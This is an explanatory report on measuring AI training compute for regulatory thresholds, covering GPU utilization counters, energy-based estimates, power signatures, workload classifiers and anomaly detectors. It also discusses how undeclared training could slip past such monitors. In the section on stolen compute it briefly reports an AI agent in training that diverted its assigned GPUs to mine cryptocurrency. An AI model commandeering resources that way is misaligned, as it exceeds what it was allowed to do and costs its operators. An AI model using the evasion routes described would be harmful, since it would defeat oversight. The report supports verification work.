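Some of a busy tensor core's work can be wasted on multiplying zeros, which software adds as padding when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 requires 2 × 1,000³, or 2.00 billion, operations. If the blocks measure 128 on each side, the hardware treats the matrices as 1,024 by 1,024 and executes 2.15 billion operations, 7 percent more.

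Pedersen and colleagues measured this excess on the H100 and the GB200, a Blackwell product. For matrices at least 4,096 wide, it averaged 2 to 3 percent when the width was a multiple of 128 and around 5 percent when they chose the width at random. The worst cases were about 9 and 12 percent. At widths below 512, which are rare in large models, the excess could be more than half.

They then ran 500 multiplications of random size, for five minutes each, in each of seven combinations of chip and number format. They knew the size and speed of every multiplication, so they could calculate the true utilization. On the H100 with 16-bit numbers, OFU was off by 1.9 percentage points on average. Correcting for the measured excess reduced this to 0.06 points. The error was larger for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, at 3.5 points before the correction and 0.5 after it. On the GB200, the errors ranged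 from 0.6 to 2.1 points and remained about one point after the correction, probably because the sampling tool slightly lowered the readings.

A monitor would have to accept the uncorrected errors, since correcting them requires either the matrix sizes or a slow profiler. It can mostly ignore errors from sampling the clock speed. Tensor pipe activity is averaged over the whole interval between readings, but clock speed is measured at a single moment. During one steady multiplication on an H100, the clock reading varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. Even so, readings every 30 seconds over 50 minutes on a GB200 were enough to determine OFU to within 0.22 points.

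### Tests on production jobs

Real training includes communication, memory traffic and matrices of many shapes. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the utilization that the training software reported for 608 jobs an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. To calculate utilization, the software derives the number of operations from the model's architecture, then divides it by the running time and the chips' peak rate.

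Average utilization was 25.0 percent by OFU and 25.1 percent by the software. For individual jobs, however, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the typical utilization, and their correlation was 0.53.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54 percent utilization, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the cluster, but its OFU was only 26 percent. The model shrank its data to a quarter of the original width before passing it to specialised sub-networks, but the software counted operations as if the width stayed the same. Another group of jobs used several types of layer, and the software counted every layer as the same type. After the researchers dropped the 82 jobs with these mistakes, the correlation rose to 0.78.

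Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software's count and not from OFU. Their numbers don't fully support this. When they corrected the count for the 288-GPU job, reported utilization fell to 18 percent, so OFU was still 39 percent higher than the corrected figure. Without the 82 jobs, one job in six still showed a gap of more than 10 points. They also looked for mistakes where the gap was widest, and this method can't find a mistake that affects both figures in the same direction.

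The gap also depended on job size. The last column of this table divides the gap by the reported utilization, because the relative error carries over into the total number of operations.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Reported utilization | Average gap | Gap relative to reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 points | 51% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 points | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 points | 45% |
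| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 points | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 points | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 points | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points | 11% |

The two figures agree to within roughly 10 percent for the largest jobs, which matter most for a compute threshold. But the gap hardly varied between jobs of the same size. On 5,888 GPUs, it was 1.5 points, give or take 0.2. This suggests that each configuration has its own bias, which a longer run wouldn't average out.

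The cause of a low OFU also can't be determined from the counter alone. One robotics run on 256 H100s had an unexpectedly low OFU because somebody had left a debugging option on, which kept the tensor cores waiting for most of each step. Switching it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. Someone watching only the counter would have had to look at the program to find the cause.

### Operations executed and operations required

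Even a perfect counter would give the number of operations the hardware executes, which can be well above the number the model mathematically requires. Padding adds a few percent, and recomputation can add a third.

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Engineers can instead discard them and recompute them by running the forward pass again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual six operations per weight per token to eight. Pedersen and colleagues saw such recomputation in a video model on 256 GPUs, where the software's utilization figure was 26 percent and OFU was 34 percent. Including the repeated pass in the software's formula raised its figure to 33 percent.

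Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow providers to leave recomputation out of their total. A run that executes 1.2 × 10^25 operations with full recomputation can therefore count as 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the EU's threshold, while a monitor relying on the counter would place it above. Developers can also repeat only part of the forward pass. If a monitor doesn't know how much they repeated, it can only infer that the total without recomputation is between 75% and 100% of the executed total, before accounting for padding.

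Number format causes a larger uncertainty. The guidelines count operations in every format equally, but an H100 tensor core does four times as many operations per busy cycle in 8-bit numbers as in TF32. On a GB200, which can also use 4-bit numbers, the ratio between 4-bit and TF32 is eight. A monitor that doesn't know the format could get an upper limit on the operation count by assuming the smallest format the chip supports. For a run on H100s that really uses 16-bit numbers, that limit would be twice the true count.

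Many large runs mix formats, and the conversion then needs an effective peak rate:

effective peak = total operations / (O₁/P₁ + O₂/P₂ + …)

Each O is the number of operations in one format, and P is the peak rate for that format. If half the operations on a GB200 use 16-bit numbers, with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 a second, and half use 4-bit numbers, with a peak of 10^16, the effective peak is 4 × 10^15. The simple average, 6.25 × 10^15, is too high because the chip spends most of its time on the slower format. With this formula, OFU and the software's figure agreed to within one point on average over 711 hours of training on 6,144 GPUs. But the tensor counter doesn't show each format's share of the operations, so that has to come from another source. The profiler Nsight Compute can count operations by format, but it slows programs too much for continuous use.

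Chip totals also cover operations that belong to no particular model, or to a different one. The Commission's guidelines exclude evaluations and failed experiments but include the compute used to generate a model's private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. A verifier could then trace a finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the total. This requires a special processor alongside each AI chip, whereas the tensor counter already exists.

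### From energy to operations

The energy method needs no counter of instructions. An experimental estimator from 2026 applies it to the Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA board that draws at most 25 W and has a GPU of the A100's generation. It uses this formula:

operations = (E − m × D − p × t) / e

E is the net energy in joules, the measured energy of the run minus what the board would have used while idle. D is the amount of data moved between memory and processor, in terabytes, and m is the energy per terabyte. The fixed overhead p is the extra power, in watts, that the board needs to run any job, and t is the running time in seconds. Subtracting mD and pt from E leaves the energy of the arithmetic, and e is the energy per operation.

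The estimator's developer measured idle power by leaving the board alone for 90 seconds and taking the median reading, 0.642 W. The board reports how busy its memory controller is but not how much data it moves, so the developer loaded a known amount of data and used the result to convert busy time into bytes. The developer couldn't measure m, p and e directly, so they chose the values that gave the best match on training runs with known numbers of operations.

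In an invented example, a run lasts 600 seconds, uses 6,000 J of net energy and moves 20 TB. If memory traffic takes 60 J per terabyte (m) and overhead draws 1 W (p), they account for 1,200 J and 600 J, which leaves 4,200 J for arithmetic. At 7 picojoules per operation, or 7 J per trillion operations, the estimate is 600 trillion operations. A power reading 5 percent too high would add 300 J to the net energy and raise the estimate by 7 percent, because the amounts subtracted for memory and overhead stay the same. If the same faulty sensor had supplied the calibration data, most of its error would cancel.

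For the test, the developer wrote a script that trained small transformers on random tokens in 26 configurations, which varied in width, depth, batch size and other settings. A tool in PyTorch, a common AI programming library, calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes. The developer kept the 21 configurations in which the GPU was active at least 80 percent of the time, reasoning that a real developer would keep expensive chips busy. The developer randomly chose 14 of these for calibration, used the other 7 for testing, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

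The average error was 4.5 percent, with almost no bias toward high or low estimates (the mean signed error was −0.4 percent). However, 59 percent of the splits contained at least one test run with an error above 10 percent. All the splits draw on the same 21 runs, so a few difficult runs could be responsible. If two of the 21 always had errors above 10 percent, 57 percent of random splits would include at least one of them among the seven test runs. The estimates may therefore be accurate for most configurations but badly wrong for a few.

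The physical meaning of the formula's terms is also less certain than it looks. The estimator uses readings from the supply line that feeds the GPU and CPU, but the board's memory system has a separate line, so the memory term may act partly as a statistical correction.

The developer also tested a version without the memory term. This version needs only a power sensor and a clock, but it has to assume a fixed amount of memory traffic per operation. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) divides a program's energy use on the larger Jetson Orin AGX between arithmetic and memory. When a program performs few operations on each byte it fetches, memory uses more energy than arithmetic, and a single figure for energy per operation is no longer accurate.

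The energy needed for the same work also depends on clock settings. When Prashanthi and colleagues ran a language model at full speed, the board drew 62.2 W and took 1.9 seconds per batch, using about 119 J. With most clocks turned far down and fewer CPU cores, it drew 15.6 W and took 16.7 seconds, using about 260 J. Subtracting idle power would remove some of this difference, but a monitor would still need to calibrate for the settings in use.

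The estimator was tested on only one small board and one number format, with no attempts to fool it. There is no matching test on data-centre GPUs, but results from Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, suggest what one would find. They made almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs and predicted power from utilization, whereas a monitor would need to estimate utilization from power. Using a separate linear fit for each GPU, their average error in predicted power was usually around 10 percent.

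Reversing that prediction to estimate utilization from power makes the error larger. On the A100, each point of utilization added about 4.5 W, and the fitted line had an average error of 11 percent. The largest batches drew 307 W on average, so an 11 percent error is 34 W, or 7.5 points of utilization. True utilization was 28 percent, so an estimate of operations from power would be off by roughly a quarter. Enskat and Wiesner reduced the error in watts to about 1 percent by fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size, but they measured this error on the same data they used for the fit. A monitor would have to know the number format and batch size to choose the right line.

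At a batch size of one, the A100 spent most of its time waiting for memory, with utilization at 0.4 percent and power at 189 W. Raising the batch size to 128 multiplied utilization by 70 but power by only 1.6. Large training runs avoid this extreme by using big batches, but decode in language-model inference is close to it. Enskat and Wiesner expect their line to fail there unless it includes a measure of memory traffic.

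### Errors near a threshold

The accuracy a monitor needs depends on how far a run is from the threshold. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the threshold is 10^25 operations. The table shows how often an estimate would fall on the wrong side of the threshold for typical errors of 5 percent and 25 percent. The first is similar to the Jetson result, and the second is similar to the average gap in NVIDIA's 608 jobs.

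| True total | Wrong side, 5% error | Wrong side, 25% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 15% | 42% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 3% | 36% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 3 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

For runs at half or three times the threshold, even the cruder estimate is good enough to tell whether a run exceeded it. At 0.95 × 10^25 operations, the cruder estimate is little better than chance, and the finer one is wrong about one time in seven. A verifier who wants to miss few violations can investigate every estimate above 0.9 × 10^25, but will then also question developers who stopped just short of the threshold. Developers have a reason to stop there, so more runs may fall in this difficult range than would by chance.

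The EU's 30 percent margin is wider than the error of either method at its best. A provider who reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. A hardware estimate accurate to 5 percent would be a much stricter check, but only if both sides counted the same operations. A misunderstanding about recomputation could shift the total by a third, and one about number format could double it.

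The choice of threshold also affects which models are difficult to judge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. A 25 percent error would rarely put a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations on the wrong side of either threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be hard to judge only under the higher threshold.

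## Observation of running clusters, and tests on misuse and faults

A count of operations doesn't show what they were for, since a chip used to train a model may perform as many in a day as one used to answer customers' questions. To tell such uses apart, a monitor needs to know what readings each normally produces. Engineers have recorded these on real machines, mostly to plan power supplies or find faults. Nobody in those studies was trying to hide AI training, so the differences they found might disappear if someone disguised the work.

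### The power of a training node

AI companies usually run H100s in nodes, servers that hold eight GPUs together with CPUs, memory and fans. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of one such node at Brookhaven National Laboratory, taking a reading once a minute from the rack's power distribution unit, outside the node. They trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, with two batch sizes, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight language model Llama 2 to answer questions about pictures. They also ran a stress test that multiplies matrices only to load the hardware.

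| Workload | Median power | GPUs busy | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 100% | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

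The two ResNet runs show that energy use can be a misleading measure of computation. Both passed the same 50,000 images through the same network 200 times, so they needed almost the same number of operations, yet the run with small batches used four times as much energy. Its GPUs were busy only about a third of the time, and the node draws nearly 2 kW even when idle. With idle power subtracted, the small-batch run still used about 3.6 times as much energy. The images were only 32 pixels wide, which makes small batches especially wasteful, so the gap would probably be smaller for a large language model.

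The Llama run and the GPU stress test differed by less than 1 percent in median power, so a meter read once a minute can show that a node is working hard, but not whether the work is AI.

The manufacturer rates the node at 10.2 kW, but even the heaviest stress test never exceeded 8.5 kW. An outsider who multiplied the rated power by the running time would overestimate the energy of the Llama run by about 32 percent. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) adds data from training on several nodes at once, recorded by the cloud provider Sustainable Metal Cloud. For the most demanding workloads, average power per node was about the same in single-node and multi-node runs, although the highest peaks occurred in multi-node runs.

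### Training and inference at ten readings a second

Faster readings show the steps of training. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) took ten readings a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US research centre whose nodes have four H100s each. They added the GPU and CPU sensor readings together. These readings may still blur the fastest changes, because the H100's default NVML reading is an average over a full second.

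During fine-tuning of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights on 2 to 16 nodes, the power stayed low for about three minutes while the nodes loaded the model and the data. Then it rose and fell rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data. The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, so the swings were eight times as large with 16 nodes as with two. This means that the nodes' power rose and fell together. If the nodes had varied independently, many of the swings would have cancelled, and the increase would have been only about 2.8 times.

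Microsoft had seen the same effect across a fleet. In a 2023 study that Vercellino and colleagues summarize, Patel and colleagues compared the peak power of clusters with the power set aside for them. Training clusters left only about 3 percent unused because all their servers peaked at once. Inference clusters left about 21 percent unused because their servers also reached high peaks, but at different times. Patel and colleagues wanted to use this margin to install more inference servers on the same supply, and their control system, POLCA, made room for about 30 percent more. The synchronized peaks in training are the useful finding for a monitor, because they can be seen from outside the servers and a single customer's inference traffic would not normally cause them.

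Average power is a much weaker clue. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a node serving a language model drew about 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second, or 80 percent of its rated 3.52 kW, and heavier traffic raised this very little. In their simulations of fully occupied data centres, based on these measurements, the one that served a model reached 80 percent of its rated power and the one that trained models reached only 73 percent. Training runs can also include long stretches of inference. When they trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 nodes, power swung between 12 and 48 kW, especially when the run paused its weight updates to generate test images, which is inference.

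*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of controlled recordings, with 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs that served a model to simulated users. The recordings cover several types of NVIDIA GPU, mostly at ten readings a second. In fine-tuning, each forward pass appears as a short burst of high power, and each backward pass is longer and more uneven. Several of these pairs make up one optimizer update. The program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals, and power then falls almost to the level of an idle GPU. Power therefore follows a short cycle of forward and backward passes within a longer cycle of checkpoints.

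To measure how regular a recording is, Wang and colleagues break the variation in power down into frequencies and calculate the share p of the variation at each of them. Their measure, spectral entropy, is

spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

where k is the number of frequencies. It is 0 if all the variation has a single frequency and 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all of them. If half the variation is at one frequency and half at another, out of 100, the result is log 2 / log 100, or 0.15.

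A regular power pattern doesn't prove that a GPU is training, though. Inference can also produce a repeating pattern when the server handles a fixed number of requests at a time. The requests in each group start together and finish at about the same time, and then the next group starts. Each group begins with the high power of prefill and continues with the lower power of decode. Real traffic is less regular, and when requests are sparse or bursty, the GPUs go idle between them, which produces deep drops like those that checkpoints cause in training. Training doesn't always produce a repeating pattern either. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* describes image classifiers whose training power was flat from start to finish.

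In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang and colleagues recorded fine-tuning with NVIDIA's "instant" power reading, but recorded most of the inference runs with a smoothed average that hides peaks shorter than a second. A classifier built on these data could therefore appear to tell training from inference when it is only detecting the smoothing. The team plans to record the instant value for inference in future.

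Data on newer chips are limited. *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads* provides several readings a second from 32 sessions on eight-GPU nodes with either the H100 or the B200, a Blackwell chip. All 32 are training sessions, so the dataset can't show how inference differs on a Blackwell node.

### Unusually costly inference requests

Some misuse of an inference service looks like ordinary customer traffic. A faulty program or a hostile user might send prompts that make the model write extremely long answers, which occupies GPUs at the provider's expense. The provider could try to detect such requests from their energy use, but existing measurements suggest that this would be difficult.

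Power alone would be a poor way to detect unusual use. Vercellino and colleagues ran a fixed batch of prompts on a node and varied the maximum length of the answers. Doubling the maximum roughly doubled the running time and energy use, but average power changed much less, because a GPU generating a longer answer does the same kind of work for more time.

Energy per token has a different weakness, which is that it varies with load. Wang and colleagues found that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, because all the requests share the energy used to fetch the weights. An ordinary request at a quiet moment can therefore use many times more energy per token than an abusive one at the busiest hour. The provider would have to correct for load, and its software already counts the tokens in every answer, which is a simpler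 signal.

The power readings may be more useful for finding work that doesn't appear in the request log at all. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a server's power from the requests it is handling. In simplified form, the power of one GPU is

P = P₀ + S / (1 + e^−z)

P₀ is the power a GPU draws when it has loaded the model but has no requests, and S is the most power that requests can add. The load index z increases with the size of the model, the number of requests and the length of the text. Over the 253 runs used for the fit, the formula's median error in average power was 2.7 percent. For 27 replays of bursty customer traffic, the median correlation between predicted and measured second-by-second power was 0.83.

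In an invented example, P₀ is 120 W and S is 500 W. On a moderately loaded GPU, extra work that raises z from 0 to 1 increases power from 370 to 486 W. On a heavily loaded GPU, raising z from 3 to 4 adds only 15 W, which is within the formula's error, so a hidden job there would show up mainly as slower answers to customers. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula for planning power supplies. Neither they nor Vercellino and colleagues tested power or energy as an alarm.

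### Recognizing programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres have been trying to identify programs from their power use for longer. Their users promise to run only approved scientific work, but some have broken that promise. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, cite researchers who were caught in 2014 mining cryptocurrency on a machine funded by the US National Science Foundation. Job names don't help administrators much, because users can call a program anything.

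Copos and Peisert put a meter on the power supply of a rack of 36 CPU-only nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 benchmark programs that imitate scientific work, 50 times each, and discarded the two that finished too quickly. They divided each recording into two-second windows, joined the windows in groups of four, and described each group with 24 features, such as its maximum and the strength of its fluctuations at different time scales. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to match the features to the programs.

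With only one program running on the rack, the classifier recognized three of the ten programs perfectly. All three came from a group of benchmarks that drew much more current than the others. Its detection rate for a program called CG was 3 percent, because it mistook most CG runs for two similar programs. It found every run of IS, a sorting program, but it also mislabeled so many other runs as IS that only 17 percent of its IS labels were correct.

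A production rack usually runs several programs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recordings together, since the currents drawn by separate nodes add up. One heavy program still had a detection rate of about 93 percent with ten others running, but some lighter ones soon became undetectable as more programs were added. Most of this loss appears to come from the mixing itself, because an estimate of the most information any method could extract from the mixed signal fell at a similar rate.

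In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the approach in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, using a single IBM server, six benchmarks and 200 power readings a second at the wall socket. They trained on four runs of each benchmark and tested on two. They scored 98 percent on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of correct labels. The score fell to 85 percent when the same benchmarks used varying numbers of parallel processes. In a preliminary test, they also distinguished two implementations of the same benchmarks with a score of 88 percent. The power signature therefore depends partly on how a program is written and configured, so an innocent software update could make approved work look unfamiliar.

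*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) is the only large public test on AI workloads. Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 training jobs on a cluster of V100 GPUs and labelled each with one of 26 types of neural network, some of which differed only in size. Each test used one minute of telemetry with seven readings: power, two temperatures, two kinds of utilization, and used and free memory.

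Their best method reduced that minute to 28 numbers. Seven are variances, which measure how much each reading varied, and 21 are covariances, which measure how much each pair of readings varied together. Using these, a random forest identified the right type of network 93 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. For the first minute, the best result of any method was 83 percent, probably because loading data looks much the same for every type of network. Many jobs used several GPUs, whose recordings are nearly identical. The published description doesn't state whether all the recordings from one job were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the test data may have included near copies of the training data.

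All 3,430 jobs were AI training, so the results don't show whether the method can separate training from inference or from scientific computing. Later laboratory studies tested that distinction, some of them against deliberate evasion. In all three of these supercomputer studies, the classifier also chose only among programs it had already seen. An ordinary random forest has to give an unfamiliar program one of the familiar labels. Copos and Peisert report that between 10 and 50 programs account for 60 to 80 percent of the work at many supercomputer centres. Even a classifier that recognized those programs perfectly would leave at least a fifth of the work unidentified, including any cryptocurrency mining.

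### Cryptocurrency mining and stolen compute

Mining is the most common example of stolen computing in this literature, because it turns GPU time directly into money. A miner repeats one short calculation in search of a rare result, so its signals should look steadier than those of most legitimate work. Good measurements of mining on data-centre GPUs are hard to find.

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) recorded simulated mining, training, inference, data theft and an attack on memory on an L40S, an NVIDIA data-centre card. Each recording lasted five minutes, with ten readings a second. Training drew 349 W and kept the processor busy almost all the time. The miner drew 87 W with high clock speeds, but the reported processor activity was zero. Benda and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign of mining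 code that evades the activity reading.

Benda and colleagues plotted six workloads and found that they formed separate clusters, but they had one recording of each and did not test a detector. Their own description also suggests that the simulated miner and the simulated data theft may not have run as intended. The miner was supposed to run the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, which should have drawn about 349 W, but its readings were much like those expected from a program that had opened the GPU and was hardly computing. The data theft was supposed to copy one gigabyte after another from the GPU to the host computer, but the recorded data rate was 603 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a single copy would take 28 minutes, over five times as long as the recording. A monitor that used these patterns as alarms might respond to a fault in the experiment rather than to misuse.

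They also report that, in earlier recordings, an idle GPU appeared to be 99 percent busy because the scheduler had given it to another user at the same time. This problem affects any monitor of shared machines, because readings from a shared GPU combine the activity of everyone on it.

In a more recent incident, researchers at Alibaba reported that an AI agent they were training had diverted GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall alerted them by flagging suspicious network traffic from the training servers. Power monitoring would probably have missed the mining, since GPUs in a training cluster are supposed to be busy. A miner has to communicate with the outside world to be paid, so the owner of a cluster can watch network traffic as well as power. Network traffic may not reveal secret AI training, however, because the training needn't send anything out while it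 runs.

### An unsupervised detector, step by step

Unlike a recognizer, an unsupervised detector needs no labelled examples, because it learns what is normal from the readings themselves and flags whatever deviates. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Unveil, built for cloud providers, who can't see inside their customers' programs. It looks for faults that slow a job down without stopping it, such as a process that runs too far from the network card it uses.

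Unveil takes about 400 readings from each host computer ten times a second, covering processors, memory, network and storage as well as the GPUs. To choose them, Chen and colleagues started with about 700, recorded them on 30 workloads, grouped those that rose and fell together, and kept one from each group.

The software then cuts the stream into three-second windows, with a new window starting every second. For each reading in each window, it calculates statistics such as the average, the variance, and how closely each value resembles the ones before it. Three methods compare these statistics with those of all earlier windows from the same run.

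The simplest method is the z-score, which expresses how unusual one value is:

z = (value − average of earlier values) / standard deviation of earlier values

A z-score can't detect two readings that are individually normal but don't belong together. For this, Unveil uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For two readings with z-scores a and b and a correlation of r, it is

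distance = √((a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²))

Suppose power and processor activity have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the Mahalanobis distance from the average is 1.6, which is unremarkable. If power is 1.5 above and activity 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself. High power with little reported activity could point to work the activity reading has missed.

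The third method, an isolation forest, makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate a window from all the others. An unusual window needs few cuts. Unveil flags a window when at least two of the three methods classify it as unusual.

For every flagged window, Unveil ranks the statistics by z-score and goes down the list until it has three different kinds of reading, such as GPU power, storage delay and network traffic. These three, with the statistics that made them stand out, form a fingerprint. If at least two of the three match the fingerprint of a known fault, Unveil runs a prepared repair script. If nothing matches, it writes the window to a log for an engineer.

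Chen and colleagues collected fingerprints by causing faults on a cluster of V100s, and then tested Unveil on L40S cards. It detected all four kinds of fault they introduced and made one false identification. Results for individual windows were weaker. During a fault, 40 percent of the windows Unveil flagged matched the expected fingerprint, and it flagged 51 percent of the windows that had that fingerprint. When a flag from any one of the methods was enough, it flagged 81 percent of the windows with the fingerprint, but only 6 percent of the flagged windows matched. Chen and colleagues had no independent record of which windows the faults affected, so these figures are not true detection rates.

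In one test, the fault was a 100 W power limit on cards built for 350 W, while they served a language model to one user at a time. Unveil found it in 34 seconds, though a fall in power that large should be easy to find. The cards still produced tokens at 93 percent of their normal speed. Decode depends mainly on memory, so an inference server's power can fall sharply with little change in its output.

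Other detectors did worse in the same study. Prodigy, an older detector, learned from a healthy run and then raised alarms on more than half the windows of other healthy runs. *eACGM* (2025) describes an unsupervised detector that was 65 percent accurate on GPU readings when several programs competed for the same GPU. When Chen and colleagues ran this detector outside the customer's virtual machine, where a cloud provider would have to put it, it missed all four faults.

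### From faults to undeclared work

A detector like Unveil would have trouble with undeclared training because it compares a run with its own past. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a fault that is present from the start and never changes. A secret training run that begins when the customer rents the machine would be such a case, because the detector would treat the training as its normal baseline. If the training began later, the change might trigger a few flags, but each new window also updates the baseline, so the flags would gradually stop.

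The number of flags is also a problem. The z-score and Mahalanobis methods flag a window when it scores above 99 percent of earlier ones, so each flags about 1 percent of windows even if nothing is wrong. With a new window every second, each method produces about 860 flags a day per host. Requiring two methods to agree reduces the number, and the fingerprints remove most of the rest. In healthy runs, no flagged window matched a known fault. But this filter works only for faults that engineers have seen before. Undeclared training would have no fingerprint unless somebody had recorded examples of it, and then the task would again be to recognize a known pattern.

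*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) proposes that when a GPU loses its connection to the host computer, the first signs are late or missing telemetry, while the values that do arrive look normal. A monitor that skips over gaps would miss both these failures and deliberate interruptions by an operator. A gap alone wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart.

Such ideas are hard to test because most public recordings of GPU clusters don't include the scheduler's log of which nodes failed and why. Without it, researchers can't tell whether an odd reading preceded a failure or only reflected a change of workload. Research on misuse has the same problem, because recordings of real clusters rarely include a reliable account of what every user was running. Tang and colleagues could label their 3,430 jobs only because they had run the jobs themselves.

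## Theory: how much computation a power reading leaves unexplained

Recordings of cooperative clusters can't show how much extra work a dishonest operator could run without raising suspicion. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived a formula for the largest number of undeclared operations a chip could perform while its energy use still looked like that of its declared work. They then measured the quantities in the formula on NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

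In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered using power meters outside the chip to check compliance with treaties, but warned that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the meters' margin of error. The formula quantifies that margin for a single chip.

Kimpson and colleagues make several assumptions that favor the verifier. Nobody can tamper with its power meter, which they treat as error-free because random errors average out over a long observation. Another method has already confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared number format, so the verifier only has to decide whether the chip did anything else.

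### One reading, many amounts of work

A chip's power draw has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it is doing arithmetic, including leakage. The equation follows from the standard formula for switching power, activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Frequency equals operations per second divided by operations per clock cycle, and substituting this gives

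energy per operation = activity × capacitance × voltage² / operations per cycle

Frequency no longer appears, so an operation uses the same amount of energy at any clock speed if the voltage stays the same. In practice, though, chips lower their voltage when they slow down.

The verifier has to work out the number of operations from the total power alone, without knowing the overhead or the energy per operation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meter shows 250 W, the overhead is between 60 and 100 W, and each operation uses between 1 and 2 picojoules (pJ). If the overhead is 100 W and each operation uses 2 pJ, the remaining 150 W supports 75 trillion operations per second. If the overhead is 60 W and each operation uses 1 pJ, the remaining 190 W supports 190 trillion. Any rate between these two also fits the reading. A better meter or a longer observation wouldn't narrow this range,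 because it comes from the unknown overhead and energy per operation rather than from measurement noise.

The energy-based estimator on the small Jetson board had an error of only 4.5 percent, but its tests used one number format and one kind of random data, so the energy per operation hardly varied. An operator trying to mislead a verifier has no reason to keep the energy per operation constant.

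### Energy per operation on an A100

To find out how much the energy per operation can vary, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 repeatedly multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices in runs of about 1.5 seconds. They divided the energy used by the number of operations, which follows from the matrix size. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, six patterns of values and two locations for the data. To isolate one factor, they held the other two fixed and compared the settings that used the most and least energy per operation.

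| Factor | Most expensive relative to cheapest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | measured |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 times | measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 times | measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 times | estimated |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 25-fold range the team found between the combination that used the least energy (0.79 pJ) and the one that used the most (19.5 pJ). The lowest-energy combination used 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest-energy one used 32-bit numbers, which the A100 processes in its ordinary arithmetic units instead of its tensor cores.

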